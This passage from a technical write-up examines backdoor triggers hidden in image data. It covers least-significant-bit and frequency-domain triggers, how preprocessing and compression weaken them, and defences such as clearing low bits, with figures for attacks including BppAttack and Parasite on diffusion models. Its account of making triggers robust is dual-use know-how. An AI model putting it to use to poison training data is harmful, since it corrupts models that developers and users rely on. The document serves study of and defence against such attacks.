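Li, Chen and Chen also tested a trigger built from compression itself, in which the encoder preserves more detail in some squares of the image than in others. Of the two grids they compared, the one that better survived recompression was also easier to detect. After a further round of JPEG at quality 75, the two-by-two grid succeeded 95.65% of the time on GTSRB and the eight-by-eight grid 88.87%. A simple detector trained on each pattern had a balanced accuracy of 86.9% for the two-by-two grid and 71.0% for the eight-by-eight grid, where guessing gives 50%.

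### Resizing, cropping and flipping

Guo and colleagues call resizing the most common preprocessing step, since a network expects images of one size. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which partly cancels out a random-looking payload. If software halves the width and height of a 32×32 colour image by averaging each group of four pixels, the fixed pattern becomes half as strong and covers a quarter as many values. In the simple filter model used above to estimate learnability, this reduces the signal to a quarter. With one bit per value and the same assumed spread of 10 in the prediction errors, the filter's accuracy drops from 92% to 64%. With four bits, it still classifies almost every image correctly.

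A network can learn a blurred pattern if the software blurs it the same way every time, which is possible when all the files have the same size. Photographs from the web vary in size, so resizing stretches the same payload differently in each one.

Random cropping and flipping move the payload without blurring it. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a border of four pixels, cuts out a 32×32 square at random and mirrors half the images. This gives 81 possible positions and two orientations. If the training set has 200 poisoned images, only about one per epoch would show the trigger exactly where it appears at test time. This would badly weaken a random payload. The "Apple" text should be less affected because it repeats across the image, although mirroring reverses its order.

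Even visible triggers are sensitive to position. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, altered a square trigger before adding it to face photographs. The unaltered trigger succeeded about 89% of the time. Moving it or covering part of it lowered the success rate most, and shrinking it lowered the rate more than enlarging it did. When they shifted the trigger step by step, the success rate peaked again at multiples of eight pixels. They suggest that JPEG's eight-pixel blocks may be the cause, since they had saved the test images as JPEGs at quality 75.

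### Added noise

Random noise with a standard deviation of 2 makes a message in the lowest bits nearly unreadable, but it has little effect on a filter that detects a trigger by adding up thousands of values. In the same model, with one bit per value, the filter's accuracy stays at about 91%. Noise with a standard deviation of 28 lowers it to 68%.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested noise up to that level on photographs of dogs, changing only the test images. They found that noise and compression could disable almost all the invisible triggers they compared, a set that included BppAttack and ISSBA but no LSB trigger. They used JPEG qualities from 1 to 30, which compress images far more harshly than the usual 75.

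Printing a picture and photographing the print combines blur, noise and changes in position. In the same study, this cut BppAttack's success rate from 91.29% to 9.52% and ISSBA's from 99.43% to zero. Judging by the percentages, the test used only 42 pictures. The BadNets patch's success rate also fell to zero, so a visible trigger doesn't necessarily survive.

### Clearing the lowest bits on purpose

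A defender can also remove the trigger deliberately by clearing the k lowest bits of every value, which is the subtraction step of k-LSB embedding with no payload added. At k = 4, a clean value of 138 and its triggered value of 133, which carries a payload of 5, both become 128. Because LSB replacement never changes the higher bits, a clean image and its triggered copy become identical, so no network can tell them apart. Replacing the cleared bits with random ones has much the same effect, because the new bits don't depend on the old payload.

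A developer who clears the low bits before training removes the trigger but not the false labels, so the poisoned cat images are still labeled "truck". Without a trigger, these errors do little for the attacker, but large numbers of them can lower clean accuracy. The images are therefore still worth finding and removing, preferably before clearing the bits, since clearing also destroys the evidence of the trigger.

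Clearing the least significant bits of input images at test time protects a model that someone else trained. The backdoor remains in the weights, but the payload never reaches the model. The attack success rate should fall to the rate at which the model assigns the attacker's label to clean images with the same bits cleared.

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) provides a good estimate of how much accuracy is lost when images have fewer colour levels. It reduces the levels in test images to counter adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a model trained without a backdoor. The networks had been trained on images with all 256 levels.

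| Bits removed (k) | Levels left | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 94.84% | 69.70% |
| 3 | 32 | 94.55% | 69.40% |
| 4 | 16 | 93.11% | 68.00% |

*Feature Squeezing* has no results for removing one or two bits, but doing so changes the image less than removing three and should lower accuracy by at most about 0.3 points. On MNIST, removing seven of the eight bits lowered accuracy only from 99.43% to 99.33%, so a digit classifier can discard every bit plane in which an LSB trigger could plausibly hide.

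Clearing too few bit planes can leave a working trigger. On a CIFAR-10 image, the "Apple" text puts 928 of its bits in the second plane. If the defender clears only the lowest plane, those bits remain, with a total strength of 928 by the measure used earlier. That is more than twice the strength of the 200-character text that a network eventually learned. Clearing two planes removes the text. Clearing three planes of the four-bit texture block leaves a strength of 12,288, more than that of the three-bit block that succeeded 98.16% of the time. Clearing four planes is a sensible minimum for photographs, because a payload in the fifth is much easier to see.

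The software must also set the low bits to zero, which many tools for reducing colour depth do not do. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a library of defences, divides the range from 0 to 255 into equal steps and rounds down. With four bits left, the levels are 17 apart. A clean 138 becomes 136, but the triggered 133 becomes 119, so the difference grows from 5 to 17. By calculation, if pixel values are spread evenly over the range, the trigger's average pattern survives at full strength. *Feature Squeezing* rounds to the nearest level instead, which preserves nearly as much of the pattern. If the defender corrects for the slight darkening that clearing bits causes, the paper's accuracy figures are still a fair guide to how clearing affects accuracy, because both methods leave the same number of levels.

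*Feature Squeezing* also uses the reduction for detection. It runs the model on the original image and the reduced one, then adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. A total near 0 means the probabilities barely changed, and a total near 2 means almost all the probability moved to different classes. The paper did not test backdoors, but the same comparison should expose an LSB trigger if the defender clears enough bits, because the prediction would change from the attacker's label to the true one.

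### When reduced colour depth is the trigger

BppAttack complicates this defence because its trigger reduces each colour channel to 32 levels, the same number that remain after clearing three bits. Networks had difficulty learning such a small change through ordinary training, so Wang, Zhai and Ma controlled the training and added altered images that taught the network to ignore similar changes. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy on clean images was 94.54%, compared with 94.88% without the attack.

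A customer who clears the three lowest bits of every image submitted to such a model could make ordinary photographs look like triggered ones. Wang, Zhai and Ma did not test this, and the backdoor might not respond, because their trigger also includes dithering, which clearing does not reproduce. The customer can check by classifying some clean images with and without their low bits. If many of the answers switch to the same label, the model is suspect. Replacing the low bits with random bits is safer than clearing them because it doesn't reduce the number of levels.

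Clearing the three lowest bits wouldn't remove BppAttack's trigger either. By calculation, each of its 32 levels falls into a different block of eight values, so the levels stay distinct and the dithered grain survives. A clean photograph with the same bits cleared would have smooth bands in those places.

### Why some attacks hide the trigger in frequencies

An attacker who expects compression can change JPEG-style coefficients directly instead of pixel bits. Random k-LSB noise spreads evenly over all 64 coefficients of a block, so each changes too little to survive compression. Suppose the attacker instead shifts the coefficient of one coarse pattern by 10, twice a quantization step of 5. The calculated root-mean-square change in the block's pixel values is then only 1.25, less than with random two-bit embedding, and the calculated PSNR is about 46 dB.

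Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Parasite*, use this approach against diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. In image-to-image generation, the model first adds noise to a picture that the user supplies, which would swamp a change of one or two steps per pixel. Parasite hides a second picture in the first, and the backdoored model produces the hidden picture as its output. The embedding is

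x′ = IDCT(DCT(x) + λ · f(x, y))

where x is the cover image, y is the hidden picture, f chooses which coefficients to change and by how much, λ sets the strength, and IDCT turns the coefficients back into pixels. The attack succeeded between 97.6% and 99.7% of the time on two versions of Stable Diffusion.

As usual, a stronger trigger is easier for the model to detect but also easier to see. At λ = 0.25 the hidden shape was easy to see, below 0.1 it was almost invisible, and at 0.01 the model seemed unable to detect it. Chen and colleagues chose 0.05.

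They chose the DCT because data hidden with it can usually survive moderate compression and noise, but they report no compression test. They do report results for different values of strength, a setting that normally controls how much noise the model adds to the supplied picture. The hidden picture remained recognisable in the output at strengths up to 0.6 and disappeared above 0.8.

Writing a trigger into frequency coefficients does not by itself make it robust. FTrojan also does this, but in tests on CIFAR-10 by Li, Chen and Chen, it succeeded only 12.35% of the time after JPEG 2000 compression. They say such triggers fail because they depend on fine detail, which compression discards first.
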